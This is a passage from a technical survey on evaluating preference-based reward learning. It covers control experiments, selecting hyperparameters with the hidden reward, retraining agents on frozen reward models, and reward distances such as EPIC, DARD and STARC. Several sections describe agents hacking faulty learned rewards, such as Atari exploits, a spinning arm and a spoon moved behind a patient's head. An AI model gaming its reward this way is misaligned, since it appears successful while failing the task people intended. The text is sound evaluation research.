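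*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) uses a version of Lunar Lander that always lasts 250 steps. After the lander comes to rest or crashes, it receives +1 or −1 on every remaining step, whereas the usual version ends the episode with a single +100 or −100. A lander that comes to rest at step 200 therefore gains about 50 points instead of 100, and one that crashes at step 50 loses about 200 instead of 100. The best average the paper reports for this task is −34, which can't be judged against the usual threshold of 200 because the two numbers are on different scales.

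The change is larger still in Cliff Walking, where the agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal. Until it gets there, it loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off a cliff. The shortest route takes 13 moves and scores −13 in the standard version. The modified version lasts 250 steps and pays 5 points for each step spent at the goal, so the same route scores about 1,170.

For modified tasks like these, a more useful reference is an agent trained directly on the modified reward.

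### Recorded data that needs no reward

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and never acts in the environment during training. In the preference-based version, researchers fit a reward model to comparisons of recorded clips, use it to assign a reward to every recorded step, and train the agent on the labelled dataset.

Shin and colleagues tested how much the assigned rewards matter. They took 17 tasks from D4RL, the collection of recorded behaviour mentioned earlier, and replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward. They trained most of their agents with an algorithm called AWR, which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with better results. The weight is

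$$\exp\left(\frac{R - V}{\beta}\right)$$

where *R* is the return that followed the action, *V* is the return the algorithm expected, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. If all rewards are zero, then *R* and *V* are both zero, every weight is 1, and AWR becomes plain imitation.

The table shows five of the datasets, with scores rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 100. The last column gives scores for agents trained on a reward learned from simulated preferences, with queries chosen where several reward models disagreed.

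| Dataset | All zeros | Constant average | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 10 | 13 | 94 |
| Medium maze | −11 | −16 | 86 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 93 | 95 | 100 |
| Hopper, medium | 83 | 104 | 94 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 91 | 108 | 98 |

A paper that reported only the last column could present all five results as successes. In the mazes, the learned reward accounted for nearly all of the score. On the two Hopper datasets, agents trained on the learned reward scored lower than agents trained on a constant one. For their main experiments, Shin and colleagues kept only the five of 17 tasks on which uninformative rewards lowered the agent's performance by at least 20% by their measure. One of the five, a simulated kitchen, is a doubtful choice because its printed score is 0.3 both with the true reward and with all rewards set to zero.

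Episode endings explain part of the Hopper result. A Hopper episode stops when the robot falls, so a positive constant reward gives more weight to actions from long episodes, in which the robot stayed up. Shin and colleagues point out this leak in general terms. In their results, the constant reward scored higher than an all-zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, by between 29 and 229 points of raw return. Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, and the constant reward scored higher on three of those datasets and lower on two. The scores are averages of three runs, so the individual gaps are uncertain, but the overall pattern is consistent with an effect of episode length.

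Some of the other cases in which a useless reward matched the true reward are less informative than they look, because the agent trained on the true reward performed poorly. On half-cheetah data recorded from an expert, that agent's return was only 468, compared with 4,096 on data from a mediocre policy.

### Wrong rewards and the "survival instinct"

In a larger study, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. They used three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

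On Hopper, agents trained with these wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that recorded the data, and better than plain imitation. They sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the rewards favoured staying upright.

Li, Misra and colleagues attribute this to *pessimism*, a feature of offline algorithms. An offline agent cannot try an action to see what happens, so most algorithms treat anything outside the data as bad. Suppose a full episode lasts 100 steps, every recorded reward is zero, and the algorithm values each step beyond the data at −1, the lowest possible reward. A recording that stops at step 40 because the robot fell is then worth −60, while one that runs to the end is worth 0, so the agent learns to behave as in the longer recording.

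The same arithmetic can make the agent prefer to keep hopping even when the reward is reversed. If hopping earns 0.5 per step and the researchers change it to −0.5, the long recording is worth −50. The short one is worth −80, with −20 for its 40 steps and −60 for the missing ones.

Withholding the end-of-episode signal, as Christiano and colleagues did, would not close this leak. Li, Misra and colleagues removed the terminal steps from the Hopper and walker datasets before training on wrong rewards, and the agents still did well on many of them. The recordings still stop where the robot fell, and a pessimistic algorithm avoids situations that are missing from its data.

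Pessimism helps only if the behaviour that stays within the data is also good behaviour. The results therefore varied by dataset:

- **Long recordings are the good ones.** On three datasets in which longer episodes had higher returns (Hopper random, Hopper medium and walker medium), the two most reliably pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, generally did well with wrong rewards.
- **All recordings come from an expert.** Staying within the data means acting like the expert. All five algorithms reached expert level on the half-cheetah expert data with wrong rewards.
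- **The recordings are varied.** The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and the walker contain many ways to stay upright, some of them poor. Agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents with the true one.
- **All recordings have the same length.** On the remaining half-cheetah datasets, wrong rewards mostly gave results no better than imitation.

The robot-arm tasks have a similar bias. A successful recording ends at the goal with a signal that the algorithm treats as indefinite success, while a failed one runs out of time after 500 steps. ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally matched or beat imitation, and they clearly beat it on tasks such as pushing an object.

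On Hopper medium-replay, Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward did as well as the true reward, while Li, Misra and colleagues found that the reward usually mattered. The choice of algorithm probably explains the difference. AWR's return of 1,046 with the true reward is about 33 on the D4RL scale, so a bad reward could not lower it much. Yuan and colleagues used a different algorithm, and their agents scored between 27.5 and 85.8 on this dataset depending on which learned reward they trained on. Because the effect of the reward on a dataset depends on the algorithm, a control run has to use the same algorithm as the main experiment.

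Among Yuan and colleagues' results, a control would be most useful on the walker medium-expert data, where agents trained on their four learned rewards scored between 96.4 and 108.4. All four agents had the same recordings and algorithm, so the differences between their scores reflect the reward models, but the high level they share may not. The results table includes no agent trained on zero or constant rewards, so a reader cannot tell whether an uninformative reward would have scored 20 or 95.

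Li, Misra and colleagues see this as an opportunity as well as a problem, since a carefully chosen dataset could train a safe policy even with a poor reward. That would be useful in practice, but the policy's safety would be due to the choice of data, not the reward.

### Choices made by looking at the hidden reward

The hidden reward can also influence a result without reaching the agent. Researchers see how each trial run scores on the hidden reward and keep the settings that work, but a user with a real task has no such score.

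Suppose eight settings of an algorithm lead to true average returns of 20, 30 and so on up to 90. A researcher who compares them on the hidden reward will publish 90, but a user who has to pick one at random will get 55 on average. Repeating the experiment with new seeds will not reveal this gap, because the best setting really does earn 90. New seeds only correct for luck, as when one of several equally good settings scores higher by chance.

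Brown and colleagues report enough detail to show the size of this effect. They compared LEOPARD, their method for learning from preferences and demonstrations together, with a standard method that trains on demonstrations first and preferences afterwards. The standard method uses a fixed number of passes over the data in each round of reward-model training. On the half-cheetah task, its average return was −389 with one pass and 1,540 with eight. Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with the best version in each case, which favours the standard method and so makes LEOPARD's return of 5,650 more convincing. But 1,540 overstates what someone using the standard method could expect without a score for choosing the number of passes.

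Brown and colleagues relied on the hidden reward for two other decisions. They set the number of labels and demonstrations so that LEOPARD would do only moderately well, because too much feedback would have made every method look good. In Cliff Walking, they left out runs whose return fell below −3,000 (equivalent to nearly 30 falls from the cliff in one episode) at any point after the first round. This removed 2 of LEOPARD's 16 runs with preferences and demonstrations, and 7 of 16 for one version of the standard method. They report these numbers, but LEOPARD's average of 670 covers only the remaining runs, and a user could not use the hidden reward to discard the others.

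Tuning can also distort conclusions about how the number of labels affects the score. Shin and colleagues varied the number of queries per round on the half-cheetah random data. The score was 31.1 with 5 queries, 41.6 with 10 and 32.5 with 20. More labels should not make a reward model worse, and they suspect the score fell with 20 because they had tuned other settings for 10.

Settings copied from earlier work carry some of the same information. Christiano and colleagues mostly used values already known to work for ordinary reinforcement learning, and adjusted only the one that controls how much the robots explore. But other researchers had found those known values by training on programmed rewards, often in the same environments.

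The choice of which run to analyse also matters. When Ibarz and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true game score, they used their most successful run with simulated labels, but they had only one run with human labels. The comparison therefore favours simulated labels, and a user could not have identified which of those runs was the best.

Some training choices can be made without the hidden reward. Yuan and colleagues set aside 10% of their preference labels and kept the version of each reward model that predicted those labels best. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the regularisation of their reward models in a similar way. LEOPARD stops training its reward model when the loss on the feedback levels off. A user with a real task could follow all three rules, although a reward model that predicts labels well does not guarantee that the agent will behave well.

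### Controls that separate the causes

Each of these leaks needs a different control experiment, run with the same learning algorithm, environment and number of training steps as the main result.

| Control | Procedure | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | Give every step the same reward, once positive and once negative | Episode endings or the recorded data are enough |
| Random reward | Draw each step's reward at random, with an average of zero | The task or the data needs no informative reward |
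| Reversed reward | Change the sign of the hidden reward | The data and the algorithm outweigh the reward |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the answers among the labelled pairs at random, then train as usual | Something other than the answers produced the result |
| Blind selection | Choose all settings without the hidden reward, then score once | The result does not depend on tuning with the hidden reward |

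Li, Misra and colleagues drew their random reward from between 0 and 1, so it averaged 0.5 per step. In CartPole, such a reward would act as a noisy positive constant, and an agent trained on it could solve the task. A random reward that averages zero removes this effect.

Training on shuffled preference labels tests more of the system than using a constant reward, which bypasses the reward model and so cannot reveal a problem inside it. With shuffled labels, the reward model still trains on the same clips and its outputs go through the same rescaling, but the labels are unrelated to the clips. If the agent succeeds anyway, the cause may be the rescaling, the episode endings, or any demonstrations supplied alongside the labels.

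In a weaker version of this control, Yuan and colleagues reversed an extra 30% of the labels for their walking and running robots, and their method kept 88% of its original score. They interpret this as resistance to noise, but it could also mean that the datasets require little information from labels. Reversing each label with a probability of 50% would separate the two explanations, because the labels would then contain no information. A collapse in the score would support Yuan and colleagues' interpretation, while a high score would point to the datasets.

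For offline datasets, Li, Misra and colleagues propose turning the controls into a single number. Write $J^*$ for an estimate of the best possible return, and $J_{\text{worst}}$ for the lowest hidden return among agents trained on zero, random and reversed rewards. Then

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\text{worst}}}$$

and the bias counts as infinite if $J_{\text{worst}}$ reaches $J^*$. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of the three agents earns 20, the bias is 1.25. If the worst earns 80, it is 5. Two of the 15 D4RL datasets, the expert recordings for Hopper and the walker, had an infinite bias with ATAC. On such a dataset a perfect reward model cannot stand out from a useless one.

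When a control scores high, the experiment cannot show whether the learned reward is good or bad, and a different dataset or a fixed-length version of the task is needed. A low control score is more informative. In Shin and colleagues' medium maze, agents trained on zero and constant rewards had raw scores of 34.5 and 30.5, while agents trained on the true reward scored 134.6. When six volunteers supplied the preferences for this maze, the best version of the method scored 122.6. Neither imitation nor a constant reward comes close to that score, so the volunteers' answers must have made the difference.

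Most of these controls need no new labels, and each takes about as much computing as one more method in the results table. Blind selection takes even less if researchers plan it from the start, since they only need to commit to a rule for choosing settings before they look at the hidden score.

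## Good agents with faulty learned rewards

A high hidden return shows that an agent behaved well, and the right controls can show that the preference labels were the reason. Neither result shows that the method recovered a reusable reward, for example one that could train another agent.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and gets a perfect score. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent that follows the same learned reward will go to C, the place the user likes least. Gleave and colleagues call the perfect score a false positive.

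A low hidden return can come from a bad learned reward or from an algorithm that failed to maximise a good one (a false negative). In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two by training a second agent on the hidden reward and comparing how much *learned* reward each agent collects. Suppose the preference-trained agent does badly on the hidden reward but collects 45 points of learned reward, while the second agent collects only 3. The algorithm found behaviour that earns a lot of learned reward, so the fault lies in the learned reward. If the totals were reversed, the algorithm would have missed behaviour that earns much more learned reward, and the reward might be fine.

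### The retraining test

A more direct way to judge a learned reward is to train a new agent on it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the *sampler*, because its behaviour supplies the clips for labelling. They call the new agent the *relearner*. The test works like this:

1. Train the sampler and the reward model together as usual, and record the sampler's hidden return.
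2. Freeze the reward model, so that no further labels can change it.
3. Create a relearner with new random parameters.
4. Train the relearner on the frozen reward alone.
5. Score it on the hidden reward and compare the result with the sampler's.

The test needs no new labels, and training a relearner takes about as much compute as an ordinary training run. The relearner should have an easier task than the sampler, because it has a fully trained reward from its first step, while the sampler started with a reward model fitted to only a few labels.

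Ibarz and colleagues ran this test on their nine Atari games in 2018. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained online, alongside a reward model that was still receiving labels. They did far worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, so the learning algorithm was working, but the agents had found loopholes in a faulty reward model.

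Ibarz and colleagues trace some of the loopholes to timing. A label on a 25-step clip shows that something in the clip was good, but not which step. If the reward model gives reward slightly before the event that earns points, an agent can keep repeating the steps that lead up to the event without ever completing it.

The samplers avoided these loopholes because labelling continued, so the annotator could mark down each exploit soon after it appeared. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score drop for a while during online training as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen rewards. A sampler's good score therefore depends on the whole series of reward models it trained on, and the last one may not be enough to train a good agent by itself.

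### More practice for the sampler, worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues built a study around the frozen-reward test, which Ibarz and colleagues had covered in half a page. They used a version of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a fixed episode length. A simulated teacher gave 2,000 preference labels in 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds, from 20,000 steps (1 million in total) to 160,000 (8 million in total). For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times, then trained five relearners on each frozen reward.

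Samplers with more practice earned higher hidden returns, but relearners trained on their rewards earned lower ones. A researcher who tuned the amount of practice by the sampler's score, as is usual, would choose 8 million steps and get the least reusable rewards. Each setting had 50 relearners, but the effective sample is somewhat smaller because each group of five shared a reward and its faults.

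McKinney and colleagues suspect that the cause is the coverage of the labelled clips. With 8 million steps, the sampler becomes competent early, so most of its clips show good running. With 1 million, the clips are spread more evenly from bad to good. A relearner starts by acting at random and has to pass through mediocre behaviour before it runs well. If the labels cover little of that middle range, the reward model may guide the relearner poorly there. This explanation fits the clips from the runs they inspected, but they did not test it, for example by adding mediocre clips to the 8-million-step data.

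They also found no such effect in a small grid of 100 cells, where the relearners' scores rose at first as the sampler got more practice, then levelled off. They suggest that in such a simple environment, a sampler either finds the best policy for its reward in every round or explores too little to learn anything, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

Another grid shows what can go wrong in places the labels don't cover. It has an inside room and an outside room, joined by a narrow doorway, and the agent receives the hidden reward for staying inside. Samplers mostly stay inside, so few labelled clips show the outside. A neural network still predicts a reward for every outside cell, and that prediction can be very high by accident. If it exceeds every predicted reward inside, a relearner will go outside and stay there.

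With a single reward network, some relearners in this grid did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues then used the average output of an ensemble of five networks as the reward, training each network on a different random resample of the labels. With this reward, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

Averaging helps because the networks make different accidental errors. If the errors were independent, averaging five networks would reduce the standard deviation of the error to 1/√5 (about 45%) of a single network's, so an outside cell would be much less likely to beat the inside ones. The samplers' scores hardly changed, so an evaluation based on samplers alone would have found no benefit.

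### Repairing a written reward

Some learned rewards do pass the test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a badly written human reward and adds a correction learned from preferences. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, for example, the written reward puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. A simulated teacher compares whole episodes from an agent trained on the current reward with episodes from a reference policy, such as one that copies a few expert demonstrations.

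The researchers trained new agents on the repaired rewards for insulin treatment, motorway traffic and pandemic restrictions, with three new seeds each. In all three environments, the new agents were close to optimal. When training continued for longer than it had during the repair, the pandemic agents improved further and the traffic agents maintained their performance, but the insulin agents eventually got worse.

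The written reward may explain why these results are better than McKinney and colleagues'. The training loss discourages corrections to episodes that the written reward already ranked correctly. In situations without labels, the agent may therefore receive something close to a reward designed by a person rather than whatever a neural network happens to output. The paper does not test this explanation.

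Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new agent for the same number of steps used during the repair. A user could follow this rule without a hidden reward, but a reward that works only up to a certain amount of training does not accurately describe the task.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

A reward model may be untrustworthy even if it correctly predicts 97% of preference labels that it has not seen. Checking the model on such labels is appealing because training relearners takes a lot of compute.

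Tien and colleagues show how badly this can mislead. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 preference labels, far more than most studies collect, and tested it on 1,770 others. A simulated teacher provided all the labels, and the inputs contained everything needed to work out the hidden reward. They then trained agents on the finished reward model with no further labels, like relearners.

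In each pair of numbers below, the agent trained on the learned reward comes first and the agent trained on the hidden reward second. The results are averages over three seeds.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen labels | Learned return | Hidden return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
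| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

On every task, the agent trained on the learned reward collected more of that reward than the competent agent did. The algorithm was therefore not at fault, according to the check described at the start of this section.

The feeding robot is the clearest case. In nearly all the recorded episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller forward gap between spoon and mouth meant a better episode. The reward model learned to give higher rewards for a smaller *signed* gap, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. This rule works almost perfectly on the recordings, but an agent that follows it moves the spoon past the patient's face and behind the head.

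The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the recordings, high speed was associated with slightly higher reward, and the reward model learned to give a small bonus for it. This bonus made little difference at the recorded speeds, but the agent spun much faster than any recorded robot, which made the total bonus large.

The number of labels also overstates the variety of the data. The 1,770 test labels cover every pair among 60 episodes. Similarly, 52,326 is the number of pairs that 324 episodes can form, so the training labels probably describe only a few hundred episodes. More comparisons among the same episodes would not have added examples of a spoon behind a patient's head.

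Reward models with higher accuracy on unseen labels did not reliably produce better agents. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the teacher's answers, some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse agents than models that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on less data. Missing information hurt performance more obviously. In another version of the feeding task, agents succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food. When it could not, they succeeded only 4% of the time, because they brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. An agent trained on the hidden reward succeeded 99% of the time even though the agent did not observe the food.

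Penalising agents for straying from the recorded behaviour made performance worse, because the agents learned to exploit the penalty too. The three tasks were chosen because they exhibit the problem, so the results do not show how common it is. Collecting labels on the agent's own behaviour during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, would probably have exposed the spinning and the misplaced spoon.

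### Why a small error can cost a lot

The *regret* of a learned reward is the hidden return lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the hidden one. Here the term applies to a whole policy, whereas Knox and colleagues used it for a single clip. A small average error in the learned reward does not guarantee low regret, as an invented example shows.

Suppose the best policy earns 1 point of hidden reward per step for 500 steps. The learned reward matches the hidden reward on every move except one, which it scores as 10 instead of 0. That move makes up one step in a thousand in the data, so the average error is 10/1,000, or 0.01 points per step. An agent that can repeat the move will do so 500 times, collecting 5,000 points of learned reward and no hidden reward. Its regret is 500 points, the best policy's entire return.

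A stricter limit on the average error does not remove the problem. If the limit is ε, any move that makes up no more than ε/10 of the data can still have its reward overestimated by 10. A guarantee of coverage would help. If every possible move made up at least 1% of the data, an average error of 0.001 would allow an overestimate of at most 0.1 on any move. Few realistic environments allow such a guarantee, because they have too many possible moves.

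*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about test data. A test set can only guarantee that a learned reward is accurate on behaviour like that in the set, and optimising a reward always changes the behaviour. The paper adds that small errors can mislead even when a test covers everything. If all hidden rewards lie between −0.01 and 0.01 and the learned rewards are the same numbers with the signs reversed, no error exceeds 0.02, yet the learned reward favours the worst possible policy.

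Large errors in a reward model can also be harmless. Ibarz and colleagues compared each reward model's training loss with the lowest loss its labels allowed. The fit looked worst in Enduro, where the loss was more than four times the minimum, but the agents beat the human expert. Enduro's score rises continuously with speed, so the simulated teacher preferred one clip even when two were nearly identical. The model missed those tiny differences but learned the important events, such as crashes.

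The loss stayed fairly close to the minimum in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two of the three games in which the frozen rewards failed. Most pairs of clips in these games are ties, because neither clip earns any points. A reward model that outputs the same number everywhere fits a tie perfectly, so a low loss is weak evidence that it has learned what earns points.

### Comparing two reward functions directly

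Researchers who have the hidden reward can compare the learned reward with it without training any agent. This comparison is difficult because two rewards can look very different and still be maximised by the same behaviour.

The simplest reason is scale, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Another is *potential shaping*, which assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for every move from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the discount factor. After discounting, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. In an endless episode, only −Φ of the starting state remains. The agent cannot influence that term, so potential shaping never changes which policy is best.

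Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both differences. It first converts each reward *R* to a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Here *m*(*s*) is the average reward for leaving *s*, with the action and the next state drawn independently at random, and $\bar m$ is the average of *m* over randomly drawn states. Any potential in the reward affects these averages too, and it cancels out. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of moves, known as the *coverage distribution*, and converts it to a Pearson distance:

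$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so a doubled reward is at distance 0 from the original.

In an invented example, an agent is either outside a room or inside it, and at each step it can stay or move. The hidden reward is 1 for being inside after the step, and γ is 0.5. Learned reward P is twice the hidden reward, plus shaping with a potential of 4 for being inside. Learned reward Q gives 1 each time the agent moves.

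| Step | Hidden | P | Q | Canonical hidden | Canonical P | Canonical Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Outside, go in | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inside, go out | 0 | −4 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Inside, stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

For example, P gives 4 for going in. Its average reward over both options is 2 from the outside state and −2 from the inside state, and the overall average is 0. The canonical value is therefore 4 − 2 + 0.5 × (−2) − 0 = 1.

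P looks odd because it gives no reward for staying inside. Its raw values are at a distance of 0.38 from the hidden reward's, but its canonical values are exactly twice the hidden reward's, so its EPIC distance is 0. Q's EPIC distance is 0.71. An agent trained on Q would move in and out forever, but it would get a perfect score if episodes began outside and lasted one step.

Gleave and colleagues give a similar case on a grid of nine squares. Two of their rewards have the same best policy when the agent always moves where it intends, so scoring agents would show no difference, but the EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policies differ, because one of the rewards makes it worthwhile to take a lower-reward path away from a cliff.

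EPIC also ignores a constant added to every reward, because it assumes that episodes never end early. In standard CartPole, episodes end when the pole falls, so adding a constant can change whether the agent balances the pole or drops it, even though the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.

### What an EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret:

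$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D$$

Here ‖*R*‖₂ measures the size of the hidden reward. *K*, which is at least 1, measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the moves that the two best policies make. The bound is loose. Suppose every hidden reward is +1 or −1, so that ‖*R*‖₂ is 1, and γ is 0.99. Even if *K* is 1, the bound is 1,600 times the distance. Discounted returns can only range from −100 to 100, so regret can't exceed 200, and the bound guarantees nothing when the distance is above 0.125.

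In practice, the distance was more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues tested several rewards in a simulated maze where the agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. Two of the rewards came from AIRL, a method that learns a reward from expert demonstrations while training an agent. The distances below use moves by a randomly acting agent as coverage.

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | Agent trained alongside | Fresh agent |
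|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 |
| Numerical reward labels | 0.04 | – | −5.5 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | – | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage", written by hand | 0.02 | – | −30.4 |

The AIRL rows are a clear example of good agents with faulty rewards. The agents trained alongside these rewards did about as well as one trained on the hidden reward, but new agents trained on them failed badly. The problem was detectable without any retraining because the EPIC distances were large.

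The researchers built Mirage as a trap. It equals the hidden reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour seldom reaches that spot, so the distance is only 0.02 with random coverage. Expert behaviour reaches it even less often, so the distance falls to 0.00005 with expert coverage. Coverage that mixes both kinds of behaviour takes the agent round the wall and then off the direct path, and the distance rises to 0.40.

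Tien and colleagues found the same dependence in rewards learned from error-prone labels. These rewards were closer to the hidden reward than rewards learned from perfect labels when compared on the recorded training episodes, but further from it when compared on the behaviour of agents trained on the learned rewards. An EPIC distance can therefore mislead in the same way as a held-out test if researchers calculate it on the same kind of behaviour.

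### Impossible moves, and a tighter link to regret

EPIC calculates canonical rewards by pairing states at random, including pairs that no single step could connect. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that the exact calculation needs the reward for every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. In larger ones, researchers estimate the canonical rewards from samples.

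Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object to comparing rewards on the impossible pairs. A learned reward for a household robot was never trained to score a jump across a room in a single step, so its output there is arbitrary. Their distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to pick next states that are roughly reachable, then applies nearly the same formula. They tested both distances on a robot arm and on a task called Bouncing Balls, in which an agent must avoid moving balls on its way to a goal.

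| Task | Source of the reward | EPIC | DARD | Hidden return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Numerical labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Robot arm | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |
| Bouncing Balls | Numerical labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |

On the robot arm, EPIC ranks the preference-based reward as the better of the two, although the agent trained on it did far worse. DARD ranks the two rewards correctly. In Bouncing Balls, both EPIC distances are close to 0.7, which suggests that the learned rewards are useless. However, the agent trained on the hidden reward averaged 9.6, and both agents trained on learned rewards beat it.

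The table also shows that DARD distances can't be compared across tasks. A distance of 0.110 went with a good agent in Bouncing Balls, while 0.064 went with a poor one on the robot arm. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD works badly where neighbouring moves all earn nearly the same reward, as when a robot takes very small steps, because the differences it measures are then mostly noise. DARD also lacks one of EPIC's advantages, which is that EPIC is meant to stay valid even if the environment's rules change.

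STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed to follow regret more closely. In the version they tested most, the canonical reward is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right]$$

where *S′* is a random next state under the environment's real rules, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from *s* under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The result is how much better or worse the action is than that policy's average choice.

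This removes shaping. Unlike EPIC and DARD, it also removes differences in how reward is spread across an action's possible outcomes when the expected reward is the same. Suppose an action leads left or right with equal probability. One reward function is 1 either way, and another is 2 for left and 0 for right. Every policy has the same expected return under both, so their STARC distance is 0. STARC then divides each canonical reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

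Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite environment there are positive constants *L* and *U* such that

$$L \cdot d \;\le\; \text{worst-case regret} \;\le\; U \cdot d$$

where *d* is the STARC distance. Regret here is a share of the gap between the best and worst possible hidden returns, and the worst case covers any change of policy that the learned reward does not count as a loss. EPIC's bound instead uses the size of the hidden reward, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same. EPIC also has no lower bound of this kind, so a large EPIC distance need not mean that anything will go wrong. McKinney and colleagues saw a hint of this in their 100-cell grid, where the EPIC distance began to grow after 400,000 steps without any harm to the relearners.

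In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the corresponding version of STARC. Estimates in larger environments are much rougher. On a simulated arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the hidden reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the reward's opposite. The estimates ranked several test rewards correctly, but without the others for comparison, nobody could have told from the 0.90 that the shaped copy was equivalent to the hidden reward.

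All three distances are therefore better for ranking candidate rewards on one task than for setting a pass mark. They also need a hidden reward, which a real task lacks. Without one, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between reward models trained with different methods or data, and placing more trust in large groups of similar models. This could fail when the models share an error. For example, however many models are trained on Tien and colleagues' feeding episodes, they might all reward moving the spoon behind the head.

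### When only the agent matters

A team that plans to freeze the sampler and use it in the environment where it trained can ignore most of these problems. McKinney and colleagues accept that retraining may not matter to someone who only needs a passable policy there. They argue that researchers should not claim such a method has learned a reward. It has learned a policy from preferences, with the reward model as a useful aid during training.

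The evidence has to match the claim. If a paper offers an agent, the right measure is the hidden return of the sampler, the agent trained alongside the reward model. If it offers a reward model, or a method for recovering what people want, it also needs either relearners, which are new agents trained from scratch on the learned reward, or a direct comparison of the learned and true rewards. Anyone who hopes to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different kind of network needs the same evidence.

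The boundary is not sharp, because a team that stops collecting labels but keeps training the agent is also using a frozen reward. Ibarz and colleagues credit continuing feedback with preventing persistent reward hacking in their games, and a team loses that protection when it stops collecting labels.

When the environment changes, a learned reward can be more useful than the original agent. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their maze, and policies trained in the original maze ran into it. New agents trained in the changed maze on the preference-based reward averaged −5.0, slightly better than the −6.6 of agents trained on the hidden reward. New agents trained on the two AIRL rewards averaged −22.7 and −29.0, although the original agents for those rewards had looked just as competent.

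## When the hidden reward differs from the intended task

Retraining tests and reward distances compare the learned reward with the hidden one, so a fault in the hidden reward carries over into their results. A programmer wrote the hidden reward, usually to keep score for human players or to help an agent learn, so it only approximates the intended task, sometimes poorly.

### Where hidden rewards come from

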